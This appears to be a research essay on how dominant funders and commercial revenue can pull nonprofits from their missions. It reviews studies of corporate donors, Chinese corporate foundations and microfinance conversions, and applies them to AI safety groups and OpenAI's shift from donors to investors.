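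Two explanations fit most of this evidence. In what the researchers call "comments-for-sale", a nonprofit changes its comments to get money. In "comments facilitation", a company notices that a nonprofit already agrees with it about an upcoming rule and gives it enough money to say so. The timing tests are much better at ruling out a permanent shared interest than a temporary one. The researchers argue that facilitation would require very precise targeting, but accept that it could happen.

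A nonprofit that receives money to say what it already believes has not changed its views, although it may spend more of its time on the donor's concerns. Whether the money changed its views matters more to anyone studying mission drift than to a regulator, who may be misled either way by comments that seem independent.

A nonprofit could also influence the company that funds it. In 2010 Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, which works to improve access to housing and credit for minorities. The next year the bank and the institute both told regulators that a proposed mortgage rule would shut out deserving borrowers. The institute's chief executive said in Chicago Booth's *Lobbying's Secret Frontier* that funding had never influenced its advocacy, and that it saw similar comments from banks as a sign that its advocacy was working. A grant could make it more likely that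 a nonprofit influences a bank by bringing them into closer contact, so the timing of donations cannot rule out this explanation.

Individual cases give clearer evidence of influence when a nonprofit reverses its position. After a $1 million gift from the Coca-Cola Foundation, a dentists' association that had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay began to describe the evidence as "unclear". Save the Children campaigned for taxes on sugary drinks in several parts of the US but stopped in 2010, a year after receiving more than $5 million from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo. In Florida, a branch of the NAACP submitted comments copied word for word from the lobbying materials of a power company that had given it $225,000. The branch's director later said that supporting the utilities was a condition of getting their money. Journalists, campaigners and lawsuits uncovered most of these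 cases because they were scandalous. The cases therefore show that donors can buy a change of position, but not how often this happens.

Bertrand and colleagues found that nonprofits focused on research or policy commented more than others but responded less to donations. This finding was at best marginally significant, so it is only weak encouragement for AI safety groups. The study also provides little evidence about dominant funders because, although it identifies individual donors, its main analysis records only whether a company gave, not how much of the nonprofit's budget the gift supplied. A $10,000 grant to a large charity therefore counts the same as one that keeps a small charity open.

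### When a dominant sponsor's interests change

Corporate foundations in China offer a more direct test, because most of them depend almost entirely on one company. *The Swaying Power of Business* (Xu, Zhao and Yang, 2026) followed 214 of them from 2009 to 2022 to see whether they changed the causes they supported when their sponsors moved into a different line of business. In about three-quarters of the yearly observations, the sponsor supplied more than 90% of the foundation's income.

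They sorted 16,765 projects into 15 causes, such as health, education and the environment. They then compared each foundation's spending in one year, $g_t$, with its spending the year before, using the same cosine measure:

$$\text{change}_t = 1 - \frac{g_t \cdot g_{t-1}}{\lVert g_t \rVert \, \lVert g_{t-1} \rVert}$$

A foundation that gives 80% of its money to environmental projects and 20% to education, and then reverses the shares, scores 0.53. One that replaces both causes with new ones scores 1. The researchers measured changes in the sponsor's business the same way, using its sales in each market.

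Corporate foundations changed their giving more when the companies that sponsor them changed their business. When the change in business was one standard deviation larger, the average foundation's change in giving was about 22% larger. Giving also mostly shifted toward causes related to the parts of the business that grew. When medical products made up more of a company's sales, its foundation gave a larger share of its money to health, and growth in polluting industries went with more giving to environmental causes. Of the six pairings of business and cause that the researchers tested, only the one for rural development showed no significant link.

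Selection is a smaller problem here than in most studies. Each foundation keeps the same sponsor while the sponsor's interests change, so the sponsor's original choice of a like-minded foundation cannot explain why the foundation later follows it into health care. The results held when the researchers looked only at changes within each foundation. Xu and colleagues still call the relationship a correlation, because something else could affect both the sponsor and the foundation. For instance, a government clean-energy campaign might lead a company to build solar panels and its foundation to fund environmental projects.

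The link was weaker in foundations whose top executives had worked in nonprofits or universities, and in those that got more of their income from governments, charities and individuals. When the researchers tested both conditions together, the executives' backgrounds still mattered, but the effect of other donors was smaller and only marginally significant. Foundations with experienced nonprofit executives may be better at attracting outside money, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

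Nonprofit executives and outside donors seemed to protect a foundation's central purpose in particular. Among foundations whose mission statements named specific causes, they weakened the sponsor's influence over those causes but had no significant effect on other giving. Such a foundation may keep its sponsor satisfied by changing its less important projects. An AI safety nonprofit could similarly try letting a patron steer its side projects while protecting its main research.

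For the result on outside donors, the researchers counted only money from non-corporate donors, who tend to care about social causes and may check how a foundation spends its money. Money from a second company would also have made the foundation less dependent on its sponsor, but might have pulled the foundation towards a second set of business interests. So the benefit may come as much from who the other donors are as from how many there are.

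A corporate foundation is also an extreme case, because the sponsor creates it, often provides its offices and staff, and usually has its own executives on the board. Its founders may have intended it to follow the company. Of the 214 foundations, 78 had missions so general, such as promoting social harmony, that almost any giving would fit them. An independent nonprofit with one large donor has more reason to resist the donor's influence, but it may not have much more power to do so if that donor supplies 90% of its income.

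### Comparing mission statements with programmes

A change in activity counts as drift only if it takes an organisation away from its purpose. In *Predicting Mission Alignment and Preventing Mission Drift*, Ma, Jing and Han (2018) tried to measure this from text by calculating the cosine similarity between foundations' mission statements and their programme descriptions. They combined the similarity scores as a sum or an average, with or without weights, and tested whether alignment varied with sources of revenue.

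Foundations with more personal donations and more revenue from services had programmes that matched their missions more closely, while those with more donations from organisations and more membership dues had programmes that matched less closely. The finding on organisations is consistent with the idea that institutional donors bring their own projects. A simple argument about concentrated funding does not explain the finding on membership dues, since dues usually come from many people who each pay a little. The finding on service revenue goes against the common fear that sales draw nonprofits away from their missions.

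These are again types of revenue, not individual payers. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because a foundation with a clear and consistent purpose may attract personal donations more easily.

The measure has weaknesses. In its simplest form, cosine similarity depends on shared words, so a mission to "relieve hunger" would seem unrelated to a programme that "delivers groceries to poor families". A charity can also describe its programmes in the language of its mission while doing something else. And if a funder persuades a charity to rewrite its mission to suit new activities, the two texts will match better even though the charity has drifted. A Coca-Cola executive edited the Global Energy Balance Network's mission statement, which could have improved the group's score on such a test.

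Funders are not the only reason nonprofits rewrite their missions. *The Effect of Networks on Organizational Missions* (Koch, Galaskiewicz and Pierson, 2014) examined whether funding and ties to other organisations predicted changes in the services and clients that nonprofits named in their mission statements. The missions of an organisation's peers were a significant predictor of these changes. Researchers who ignore peers could mistake imitation for a funder's influence, particularly if one foundation supports a group of nonprofits that know each other well.

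*Mission drift and the effectiveness of resource dependence theory* (Bullock, 2022), however, found that neither government funding nor commercial revenue was associated with more mission drift across 8,359 tax returns from 961 US public charities between 2010 and 2021. The management practices that resource dependence theory recommends also made no significant difference. This result seriously weakens any claim that outside money generally causes drift, but it does less to weaken claims about a dominant funder, because the study compared types of funding rather than individual funders.

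### Charities that depended on grants and kept their mission

Henderson and Lambert studied four charities that served people with additional needs, such as disabled children and their families. They used interviews, accounts and funding reports to judge whether each charity had drifted from its mission. The charity with the largest share of income from grants did not drift the most, which suggests that financial dependence was not the main cause.

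In 2007 the Big Lottery Fund, which distributes money from the UK's National Lottery, awarded £1 million over five years to North, which supports the families of disabled children. The fund supplied 70% of North's income at the time. It wanted evidence of results but let North decide how to collect it. North built a database of the families it helped, and later used it to find groups that no grant covered and to approach funders who might pay to support them. North came to depend less on the lottery fund, although it still got 82% of its income from grants and had low reserves. It became more formal, and staff stopped doing small favours such as taking out families' rubbish, but its main purpose stayed the same.

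South, which runs play centres for disabled children, depended less on grants, which made up 68% of its income, and had healthy reserves. The researchers thought it was the only one of the four to have moved away from its mission. South wanted to grow, so it set income targets for its fundraisers and opened services in places that funders favoured. Its chairman said it might otherwise have opened them elsewhere. It also began admitting children without disabilities at weekends, which went beyond its stated purpose. Growth raised its office costs and left it with more funders to satisfy. South's desire to expand seems to have done more damage than any single funder did.

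East sends performers into hospitals and care homes. It hired them as contractors, so its costs fell when its grants did. It could also present the same work to funders as art, health or education, which its chief executive described as slicing the pie in different ways. Its mission was broad too. It aimed to reach every "sick or vulnerable" child in Scotland, and its general manager said that "vulnerable can mean anything". A broad mission helps a charity adapt to its funders, but also makes drift harder to recognise.

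West got only 11% of its income from grants and relied mostly on investments from past legacies. It refused government money because it campaigned for better public services. Its chief executive preferred ten grants of £2,000 to one of £20,000, since the small trusts he approached asked for little more than a letter a year. Having more funders need not mean more paperwork if a charity can choose undemanding ones, although Tremblay-Boire's account of administrative drift might suggest otherwise.

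These four charities suggest why dependence leads to drift in some cases and not in others, though four cases cannot establish a general rule and much of the evidence comes from the charities' own managers. North knew more about its families than its funders did, and the lottery fund let it choose its own measures. East could shrink without closing. An AI lab may also know more about its work than its funders do, because few donors can judge its research, but a lab that has signed long contracts for computing power will find it much harder than East did to cut its costs.

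### How far the evidence applies to a single patron

To test whether a funder causes mission drift, a researcher would have to identify the funder, measure how much the nonprofit depended on its money, and show that this dependence changed the nonprofit's work. Each of the main studies does part of this.

| Study | What it measures | Is there a dominant payer? | How it handles selection |
|---|---|---|---|
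| Bertrand and colleagues | Donations from individual companies | Does not measure share of budget | Compares the same pair over time |
| Xu and colleagues | Reliance on one sponsor | Yes, usually over 90% of income | Follows the same pair as the sponsor's business changes |
| Ma and colleagues | Types of revenue | Unknown | Cannot rule out that donors chose well-aligned foundations |
| Bullock | Types of revenue | Unknown | Looks for links between revenue and drift |
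| Henderson and Lambert | Grants, and one large funder at North | At North, for a time | Relies on interviews and documents |

The strongest evidence that money changes nonprofits' behaviour concerns corporate donors that may have supplied only a small part of a nonprofit's income, while the best evidence on dominant funders concerns foundations that those funders created. Neither study examined an independent nonprofit that came to rely on one outside donor. Many AI safety groups are in that situation, including evaluators that also need access to AI labs' models.

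A better test would use a change in the patron that had nothing to do with the nonprofit. A donor might lose money in a market crash, die and leave the decisions to an heir, or move into a new industry. Researchers could then see whether grantees that relied on that donor changed their work more than similar grantees with many donors. The Chinese study comes closest, and its results suggest that having a well-matched patron does not protect a nonprofit permanently. A donor may choose an AI lab because both care about safety, and while they both do, the lab may have no reason to drift. If the donor later buys a large stake in an AI company, the lab will depend on someone whose interests have changed, but its accounts will not show the difference.

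## What happens when nonprofits turn to sales and investors

A nonprofit that loses a large gift, or whose costs outgrow its gifts, can shrink, look for more donors or start earning money. The fourth link in the chain holds only if the nonprofit starts earning money. Researchers use the term "commercialisation" for a nonprofit's growing reliance on sales, fees or investors' capital. Some nonprofits go further and convert, changing themselves, or a business they control, into a for-profit form.

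### Why nonprofits start selling

*A Total Eclipse of the Heart* (Moulick, Alexiou and colleagues, 2020) lists several pressures that push nonprofits towards sales. Costs rise faster than revenue, donations fall, and more organisations compete for what is left. Donors also dislike paying for overheads, so a nonprofit may have plenty of money for a project and very little to run the office. A large funder can easily move its support to a similar nonprofit, which weakens the bargaining position of the one it currently funds. A nonprofit may therefore start selling even when it isn't short of money.

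Whether sales make a nonprofit more independent depends on who buys. The hypothetical lab gets $40 million of its $50 million budget from one donor and the rest from many small ones. If it adds $150 million in sales of services, its budget quadruples and the donor's share falls from 80% to 20%. With thousands of customers, no single one matters much. But if one company buys everything, it supplies 75% of the budget, and the lab's funding is almost as concentrated as before, with a Herfindahl index by payer of about 0.60 instead of 0.64.

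Thousands of small customers can change a nonprofit's priorities even though none of them can give it orders, because it has to keep offering what they will pay for. It also comes to depend on employees who know how to sell, and Moulick and colleagues expected this dependence to affect how nonprofits pay their staff.

### How long donors keep their influence

They tested the idea with 2002–2015 data from 4,732 US arts and cultural nonprofits. Donors tend to expect charities to keep wages low, and many employees accept lower pay for work they believe in. If donors lost their influence as soon as they stopped supplying most of the revenue, pay should start to recover once sales pass 50% of revenue.

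Average pay per employee fell until sales made up about 75% of revenue. The proportion of staff working part-time rose until about the same point and then declined. The share of salaries that went to programme staff changed direction earlier, when sales made up around 50% of revenue. From these results, Moulick and colleagues identify two thresholds. Below about 45% commercial revenue, a nonprofit answers mainly to its donors, and above about 75% it answers mainly to the market. In between, it has to satisfy both, and its employees are worst off. Beyond the upper threshold, pay improved but never exceeded its level at nonprofits funded entirely by contributions.

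The thresholds are less precise than they sound. The researchers fitted a curve of the form

$$\text{pay} = a + b\,c + d\,c^2$$

where $c$ is the commercial share of revenue. If $b$ is negative and $d$ is positive, pay reaches its lowest point at $c = -b/(2d)$. A curve like this always turns somewhere, so it can estimate where a gradual change reverses but can't show that anything abrupt happens there. When the researchers sorted nonprofits into bands by commercial share instead, they found no significant results. The average nonprofit in the sample got 42% of its revenue from the market, and most were below the upper threshold, so the evidence is thinner for the range in which pay recovers.

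Pay is also a poor measure of mission, since a theatre that hires more part-time actors may be putting on the same plays as before. The more useful finding for AI labs is that donors' expectations seem to keep influencing a nonprofit after donors stop providing most of its money. Moulick and colleagues suggest that this is because donors provide legitimacy as well as money. A lab that values its reputation as a charity might likewise listen to its original donors for some time after investors have become its main source of funding.

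### Do sales drive donors away?

Donors may stop giving once a nonprofit starts making money, either because they think it no longer needs them or because they dislike what it has become. If many did, a nonprofit that tried selling would find it hard to go back to relying on donations.

Hung (2019), in *Knowledge Advancement in Nonprofit and Public Management Research*, combined 298 estimates from 25 studies and found that nonprofits with more commercial revenue received less in donations. The average effect, −0.03, was statistically significant but very small. Hung interprets it as a loss of three cents in donations for every extra dollar of commercial revenue. This interpretation is loose, because pooled effect sizes usually describe how closely two things move together rather than amounts of money, but a loss of about that size would deter few nonprofits.

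The relationship between commercial revenue and donations was more negative in the United States than elsewhere. Income from business unrelated to the mission had a slightly more favourable relationship with donations than commercial revenue in general, though the difference was only marginally significant. Hung attributes this to the money coming without conditions, which lets a nonprofit spend it on fundraising.

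Only 18 of the 298 estimates concerned institutional donors, such as foundations, companies and government agencies. Their reactions did not differ detectably from those of donors overall, but 18 estimates are too few to tell us much about how a funder who supplies most of a lab's budget would respond.

Hung also combined 545 estimates from 42 studies of how commercial revenue affects nonprofit "capacity", a broad category that includes finances, programmes and survival. The average effect was close to zero (−0.003) and not statistically significant. Moulick and colleagues cite one study that found a higher risk of failure among nonprofits that relied too heavily on the market, so the average may hide some bad outcomes.

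### Choosing easier clients

A nonprofit can drift from its mission by changing whom it serves, even if it keeps its donors and programmes. Researchers call it "creaming" when an organisation prefers clients who are easy to help over those with more complex needs. For instance, a job-training charity that is paid for each person it places in work has a reason to accept recent graduates and turn away people who have been unemployed for ten years.

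*More Easy to Serve Inc* (Suykens, Hvenmark and colleagues, 2025) surveyed nonprofit executives in Belgium, Sweden and the United States, which have three different types of welfare state. Of the respondents, 20.4% agreed to some degree that their organisation sometimes "prioritizes easy-to-reach individuals over individuals with more complex demands", and about a third disagreed completely.

Executives who reported more competition for money also reported more creaming, as did those whose organisations got more of their income from sales and investments. The two associations are of similar size, and neither is large. On the nine-point scale for creaming, a nonprofit that lived entirely on commercial income would score about one point higher than one with none, while moving from the lowest possible score for competition to the highest would add about 1.2 points. The researchers describe the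 link with commercial income as minor because each additional percentage point went with a rise of only 0.01, but a percentage point is a small unit. All the factors in the statistical model together explained 11% of the differences in creaming.

Several expected causes of creaming had no clear effect. Nonprofits did not report more of it when governments treated them as contractors or controlled their output more closely. Earlier interviews in British and German employment programmes had suggested otherwise. One manager explained that payment by results meant concentrating on the people who were easiest to help. Suykens and colleagues suggest that the terms of a contract may matter more than whether a nonprofit has one. Nonprofits that used business management tools, such as performance indicators, reported slightly less creaming, although critics often blame such tools for mission drift.

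The survey can't show that sales cause creaming, because it took place only once, in 2022. It also relied on executives to admit to something unflattering, and full response rates were between 12% and 18%. Outside social services, a preference for certain clients may be legitimate. Still, the result held after the researchers accounted for country, type of work and age of organisation, and it is some of the broadest evidence that nonprofits with more commercial income treat the people they serve differently.

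The equivalent in AI safety would be a nonprofit that tests models for the faults its clients want to fix and keeps postponing work on dangers no client will pay to study.

### Mozilla's dependence on Google

Mozilla is a technology nonprofit that depends on a single customer. The Mozilla Foundation, whose mission is to keep the internet open and accessible, owns the company that makes the Firefox web browser. Most of the company's revenue comes from Google, which pays to be Firefox's default search engine. Google is also Mozilla's largest competitor, since it makes Chrome, a much more popular browser.

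A dominant customer evidently does not control everything a nonprofit does. Mozilla replaced Google with Yahoo as the default search engine for US users in 2014, then returned to Google in 2017. Since 2019 Firefox has also blocked many of the tracking cookies that advertisers use to follow people between websites, apparently against the interests of Google, which makes most of its money from advertising.

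Mozilla's dependence on Google became more awkward when the US government won an antitrust case against Google and asked the court to ban its payments for default placement. Although Mozilla campaigns for a more competitive internet, its finance chief testified in 2025 that losing the payments could threaten Firefox's survival. The judge later allowed them to continue. Mozilla could reasonably argue that the web would be less open without Firefox, so its position may have been adaptation rather than drift. Outsiders can't easily tell which it was, and the same is true of labs that say they need revenue to stay at the frontier.

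### When microfinance charities became banks

Selling products or services doesn't change a nonprofit's ownership, but converting to a for-profit company can put shareholders in charge. Some of the best evidence on the effects of conversion comes from microfinance, which provides small loans to poor people. Many microfinance lenders began as charities funded by donations and low-interest loans. The Bolivian charity PRODEM became a bank in 1992, and others later did the same.

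Microfinance charities convert to companies for reasons that would be familiar to an AI lab. A charity has no shares to sell, so it struggles to raise capital for growth, and in most countries it may not accept savings deposits, which are a cheap source of money to lend. The head of Pakistan's largest microfinance programme said that commercial banks charged him up to 18%, which made conversion "a need, not a choice". But Roy Mersland, who studies these lenders, told the writer Binns that a charity can either convert to attract investors or remain a small organisation that "makes a real difference for the clients it serves".

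*From NGOs to banks* (D'Espallier, Goedecke and colleagues, 2016), which Mersland co-wrote, followed 66 lenders before and after they converted. The researchers used each lender's earlier years to predict its interest rates and costs without conversion, then subtracted the predictions from the actual figures. This helps separate the effect of conversion from trends already under way.

| Average per lender | Before | After | Change attributed to conversion |
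|---|---|---|---|
| Loan size | $566 | $1,368 | Not estimated |
| Income from loans, as a share of lending (a proxy for interest rates) | 39.5% | 33.6% | −3.9 points |
| Operating costs, as a share of lending | 31.1% | 21.8% | −1.1 points |
| Number of depositors | 8,241 | 53,117 | Not estimated |

Researchers usually treat larger loans as a sign of drift, because poorer people tend to borrow less. Loan sizes had been growing slowly, then jumped in the year of conversion and the year after. They also grew relative to national income per person, so a general rise in incomes does not explain the change.

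But borrowers paid lower interest rates after conversion, and many more people could save. D'Espallier and colleagues point out that a lender might make larger loans to old clients whose businesses have grown, or add richer clients without dropping poorer ones, and neither is necessarily drift. They couldn't tell from their figures whether this had happened or lenders had abandoned the poor, and they had no comparison group of charities that didn't convert.

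As the theory would predict, donations and subsidised loans fell sharply, and commercial debt and deposits took their place. At least half of the converted lenders no longer used either donations or subsidised loans. It is less clear whether the new shareholders did well. In the main analysis, returns on their investment were lower than predicted for about four years and much higher from the fifth year on, but most of the alternative models found lower returns over the whole period. Sherpa (2025) found that converted lenders in Nepal also became less profitable at first and more profitable later. Their loans and client numbers both grew, which Sherpa interprets as mission drift, although the growth in clients could equally mean that they reached more of the poor.

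### Was it the profit motive?

A charity that becomes a for-profit gains shareholders, but other things usually change at the same time. It may get a banking regulator, new managers and much more money. Wagenaar (2012), in *Institutional transformation and mission drift in microfinance*, could separate the effects of some of these changes because some charities changed their legal form without becoming for-profits.

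Wagenaar used data on 1,558 lenders in 102 countries from 1996 to 2010. Of the 59 charities that reorganised, 43 became for-profit and 16 remained nonprofit. Those that became for-profit made significantly larger loans on average than charities that never reorganised, and than they themselves had made in earlier years. Those that remained nonprofit showed no significant difference in either comparison. This suggests that becoming for-profit, rather than reorganisation alone, leads to larger loans. But with only 16 lenders in the second group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of reorganisation alone.

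The results for women, whom many microfinance charities set out to serve, are weaker. Women's share of clients was about 4 percentage points lower at lenders that changed form than at charities that did not, and about 3 points lower than at the same lenders before the change. But in the before-and-after comparison, Wagenaar found no significant effect of becoming for-profit in particular. The decline was smaller in countries with greater gender inequality, perhaps because lenders there cared more about reaching women.

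Regulation could explain part of the pattern. Wagenaar had no data on when lenders came under supervision, but cites earlier research in which supervised lenders made larger loans and served fewer women. Complying with regulation costs money, and large loans cost less to manage per dollar than small ones. A converted lender might therefore move away from the poorest borrowers to cover its costs, even if its shareholders never asked for more profit. However, *The Commercialization of Microfinance in Latin America* (2009) found that regulation had no direct effect on the finances or outreach of 202 lenders in 15 countries.

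Other studies have also found little or no difference. D'Espallier and colleagues cite a comparison of 132 charities with 68 shareholder-owned lenders, which found that the charities were no more socially oriented than the companies and the companies were no more commercial. Such comparisons include companies that were never charities, so they are weaker evidence about conversion than studies that follow the same lender over time. *Stemming the Tide of Mission Drift*, Frank's report for the microfinance network Women's World Banking, tracked 27 lenders between 2002 and 2006 and found that the share of women clients fell significantly after conversion. A statistical test of whether conversion caused the fall was inconclusive because the sample was too small.

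Frank also notes that founders may lose control to new shareholders when a nonprofit takes outside capital. This loss may be gradual or partial. The original charity can remain a shareholder in the new company, much as some foundations own large businesses, and managers can notice drift and respond to it. At ADOPEM, a women's development charity in the Dominican Republic, the proportion of women clients fell after it became a bank. According to a case study with the same main title as Frank's report, *Stemming the Tide of Mission Drift* (2010), the bank responded and increased the number of women it served. The number of women can rise while their share falls, so ADOPEM might have kept to its mission by one measure and drifted from it by the other.

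Together, the before-and-after studies provide fairly good evidence that microfinance charities lend larger amounts after they become for-profit. They provide weaker evidence that the share of women among their clients falls, and they do not establish that poor clients end up worse off.

### How AI labs differ

The typical lender in D'Espallier and colleagues' sample had about $7 million out on loan. A company that trains frontier AI models may need billions, which few investors can supply. A lab that converts to raise that money, as OpenAI did, could end up with a handful of investors who are as hard to replace as its first donors were. A microfinance charity can also turn investors down and keep lending to the same village. A lab can't pursue its mission on a small scale if it believes it must build the most advanced models to make them safe, though a group that only researches or tests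 models can.

Conversion also brought most microfinance lenders under closer outside supervision. All but five of the 66 were regulated, usually by banking authorities that could inspect their accounts and, in some countries, cap their interest rates. Some of the benefits to borrowers may have come from this regulation rather than from shareholders. Selling shares does not bring an AI lab under a safety regulator, so its investors may face fewer limits on their influence.

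Microfinance lenders and AI labs differ most in who is harmed when they drift from their missions. Microfinance customers are also the people the mission is meant to help, so a lender that treats them badly risks losing their business. An AI lab's customers have reason to care whether its products are reliable, but they may gain from an early release whose dangers fall mostly on other people. Someone harmed by a cyberattack or weapon that a model helped create may never have paid the lab anything, so they can't put pressure on it by taking their money elsewhere.

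## OpenAI: from a few donors to a few investors

OpenAI went from relying on donations to taking investors' capital in less than four years. Its founders later fought over the change in court, which made many of their private emails public. The emails show who funded OpenAI and what each funder wanted in return. One side or the other released most of them, so they are most reliable where the two sides agree.

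### A billion dollars pledged

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. They wanted someone other than Google to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. In its founding certificate, OpenAI promised technology that would benefit the public, open-source releases "when applicable", and no private gain for anyone. A few weeks before the founding, Musk had told Altman that an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably work better than a nonprofit alone.

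Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. According to *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024), Musk thought this figure would sound "hopeless". He urged them to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others didn't provide. They announced the $1 billion, but OpenAI received about $133.2 million in contributions between 2016 and 2020, or 13% of the pledge, according to its motion to the court (OpenAI, 2025).

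Musk gave about $38 million of that, roughly 29%. He paid $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, plus $12.7 million in office rent up to September 2020. These figures come from the undisputed facts in Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Musk's 29% share over five years understates how much OpenAI depended on him in 2017. At a meeting that November, he complained that he "didn't expect to be 70% of the cash contributions" and that people named on the website had given nothing. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reproduces Brockman's notes from the meeting. If one donor supplies 70% of the cash, the Herfindahl index by payer is at least $0.7^2 = 0.49$, so OpenAI had the equivalent of at most about two equal donors.

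### The dispute over control

Early in 2017, work on a program that played the video game Dota convinced the founders that they would need far more computing power. In July, Sutskever proposed expanding from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million, plus $5–6 million to run over the next year. He thought that less than $10 billion of hardware would eventually be enough for AGI. OpenAI published his email, along with many others, in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024).

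That summer the founders discussed a for-profit company and then argued over who would control it. Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between with OpenAI, wrote in early September that Musk seemed "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50–60%. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected this to change quickly. His wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation for the planned company on 15 September. Five days later, Sutskever and Brockman objected that the plan could give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He replied within ten minutes that they should either leave or continue as a nonprofit, and that he would "no longer fund OpenAI" until they firmly committed to staying.

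His quarterly payments may have stopped before that email. AP dates his contributions from December 2015 to May 2017, which fits the quarterly payments but not the rent. At the 2026 trial, the jury saw an email from his wealth manager, Jared Birchall, who wrote that a payment "was ready to go out" when he learned of a pause. The funding was to wait until Brockman and Sutskever "came to terms on the right path moving forward". According to The Verge's *We are now hearing about the pause in quarterly donations*, the pause came during talks about the for-profit Musk wanted.

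The two sides disagree about Musk's motive. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury Musk had used his promises of funding to bully the other founders. Musk testified that he had begun to suspect that they were swindling him and that they really wanted a company that would make as much money as possible. Either way, a donor who supplied most of the cash withheld it to influence decisions about the organisation's future. According to OpenAI, Zilis said in October that Musk wanted the others to "commit" to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, promising not to quit for some time and agreeing not to recruit one another's staff.

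Under Musk's pressure, Altman and Brockman assured him that they wanted to keep the nonprofit, but OpenAI says they never accepted his terms. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman paid for salaries and operations in the meantime. OpenAI could replace Musk as its patron, but apparently only with another rich individual. In a 2022 exchange that appears in *Highlights musk v altman openai*, Altman recalled that Hoffman "supported us in a moment where no one else would".

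Musk next proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, but the others refused. He resigned from the board in February 2018 after telling them that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports that Musk kept paying rent for an office that OpenAI shared with Neuralink, his brain-implant company. Musk testified that he gave over $10 million after the founders reassured him, according to *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's court battle*. Most of that seems to have been rent, which saved OpenAI money but could not be spent on computers.

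OpenAI soon raised more money after losing Musk's quarterly gifts. By OpenAI's account, he congratulated the others on a successful round of fundraising in January 2018. In December 2018, Altman told him that OpenAI had enough money for about two more years "even with aggressive growth". OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary three months later. The founders were planning for future costs, and Musk agreed with them about the scale. He wrote in December 2018 that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

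Personal ambition may have mattered too. In September 2017 Brockman asked himself in his private notes, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", and in November he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions". He and Sutskever also admitted to Musk that the prospect of financial returns had influenced their decisions during the negotiations. OpenAI says Musk's lawyers quoted the notes selectively. In OpenAI's fuller version of the notes, Brockman ranked a public benefit corporation first and "non-profit w/ lots of funding" second. All of this happened before OpenAI had any investors.

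### Capped profits and Microsoft's computers

OpenAI announced its for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, in March 2019. The nonprofit's board would control it, and investors' profits would be capped. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, and any profit beyond the caps would go to the nonprofit. Gonzalez Rogers found that investors and employees could receive more than $250 billion before the nonprofit got a share of what was left.

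The first round raised over $100 million. Altman told Musk that "Reid and Vinod" had led it, apparently meaning Hoffman and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla. If so, Hoffman, who had rescued the nonprofit as a donor, now had a financial interest in its company. A year earlier, Brockman had reported that his contacts had an "appetite for donations" but a "very large appetite for investments". Microsoft and other backers were unwilling to donate billions, according to Fortune (2025).

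OpenAI then moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property from the nonprofit to the company. The nonprofit kept the legal right to direct the company but gave up most of what it would need to continue its work without it.

Microsoft had supplied OpenAI with discounted computing since 2016. It began to invest in July 2019, and Gonzalez Rogers set out the terms of its three main investments:

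| Date | Investment | Most Microsoft could receive | Multiple | What else it gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 | Exclusive right to supply cloud computing; exclusive licence to sell one model for a year |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 | Wider rights to sell OpenAI's technology |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from 2025 | 6 at first | Further rights over intellectual property |

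A cap that grows by 20% a year doubles in about four years, so the limit on the largest investment was becoming steadily looser.

Microsoft now met all three conditions that resource dependence theory identifies for a funder's influence. It supplied a large share of the money, it could decide whether to invest again, and the contract ruled out other cloud suppliers. Musk had provided only cash, whereas Microsoft also provided the computers that OpenAI spent much of Microsoft's money on.

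The 2019 agreement directly limited OpenAI's ability to keep one of its founding promises, because OpenAI could not make the chosen model open source while Microsoft's licence to it lasted. This is unusually clear evidence that an investor's terms limited what a lab could do, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI would otherwise have stayed open. Sutskever had told Musk in an earlier email that it would "make sense to start being less open" as AI advanced, and Musk had replied "Yup". Withholding a model can also be a safety measure, so less openness could be adaptation rather than drift.

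When Altman described plans for a commercial venture in March 2018, Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, wondered whether "the big OpenAI donors" knew about them. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that its leaders could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". In 2020 Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

### The board dismisses Altman

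In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid". Microsoft had no seat on the board, so it could not vote against the decision. Yet Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it depended on employees and Microsoft to keep the company running. Employees threatened to resign in large numbers, which could have left the company with nobody to do its research. Many owned a stake in the company, and a planned sale of billions of dollars' worth of those stakes was at risk, according to Obsolete's *Inside OpenAI's Controversial Plan to Abandon its Nonprofit Roots*. Microsoft, which supplied the computers and most of the capital, backed Altman's return.

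Concentrated investment explains only part of this. The employees were not funders, but there were many of them, their financial interests were similar, and they acted together, which made them as hard to replace as a single large funder. A Harvard Law Review chapter, *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, argues that such "surrounding constituencies" may threaten the missions of private AI companies more than traditional shareholders do. A lab with a thousand small investors would have faced the same threat from its staff. The staff may also have had motives other than money, since the board gave them little explanation for dismissing a leader many of them supported.

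It is also unclear how much the dispute was about safety. ProMarket includes disregard for safety concerns among the board's complaints, but the board's public statement was about candour. Obsolete cites a Wall Street Journal report that executives had collected examples of Altman's alleged lies, including that the legal department had approved a release without safety testing. The episode is strong evidence that investors and employees could overrule the nonprofit's board, but weaker evidence that they did so on a question of safety.

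### Investors set deadlines

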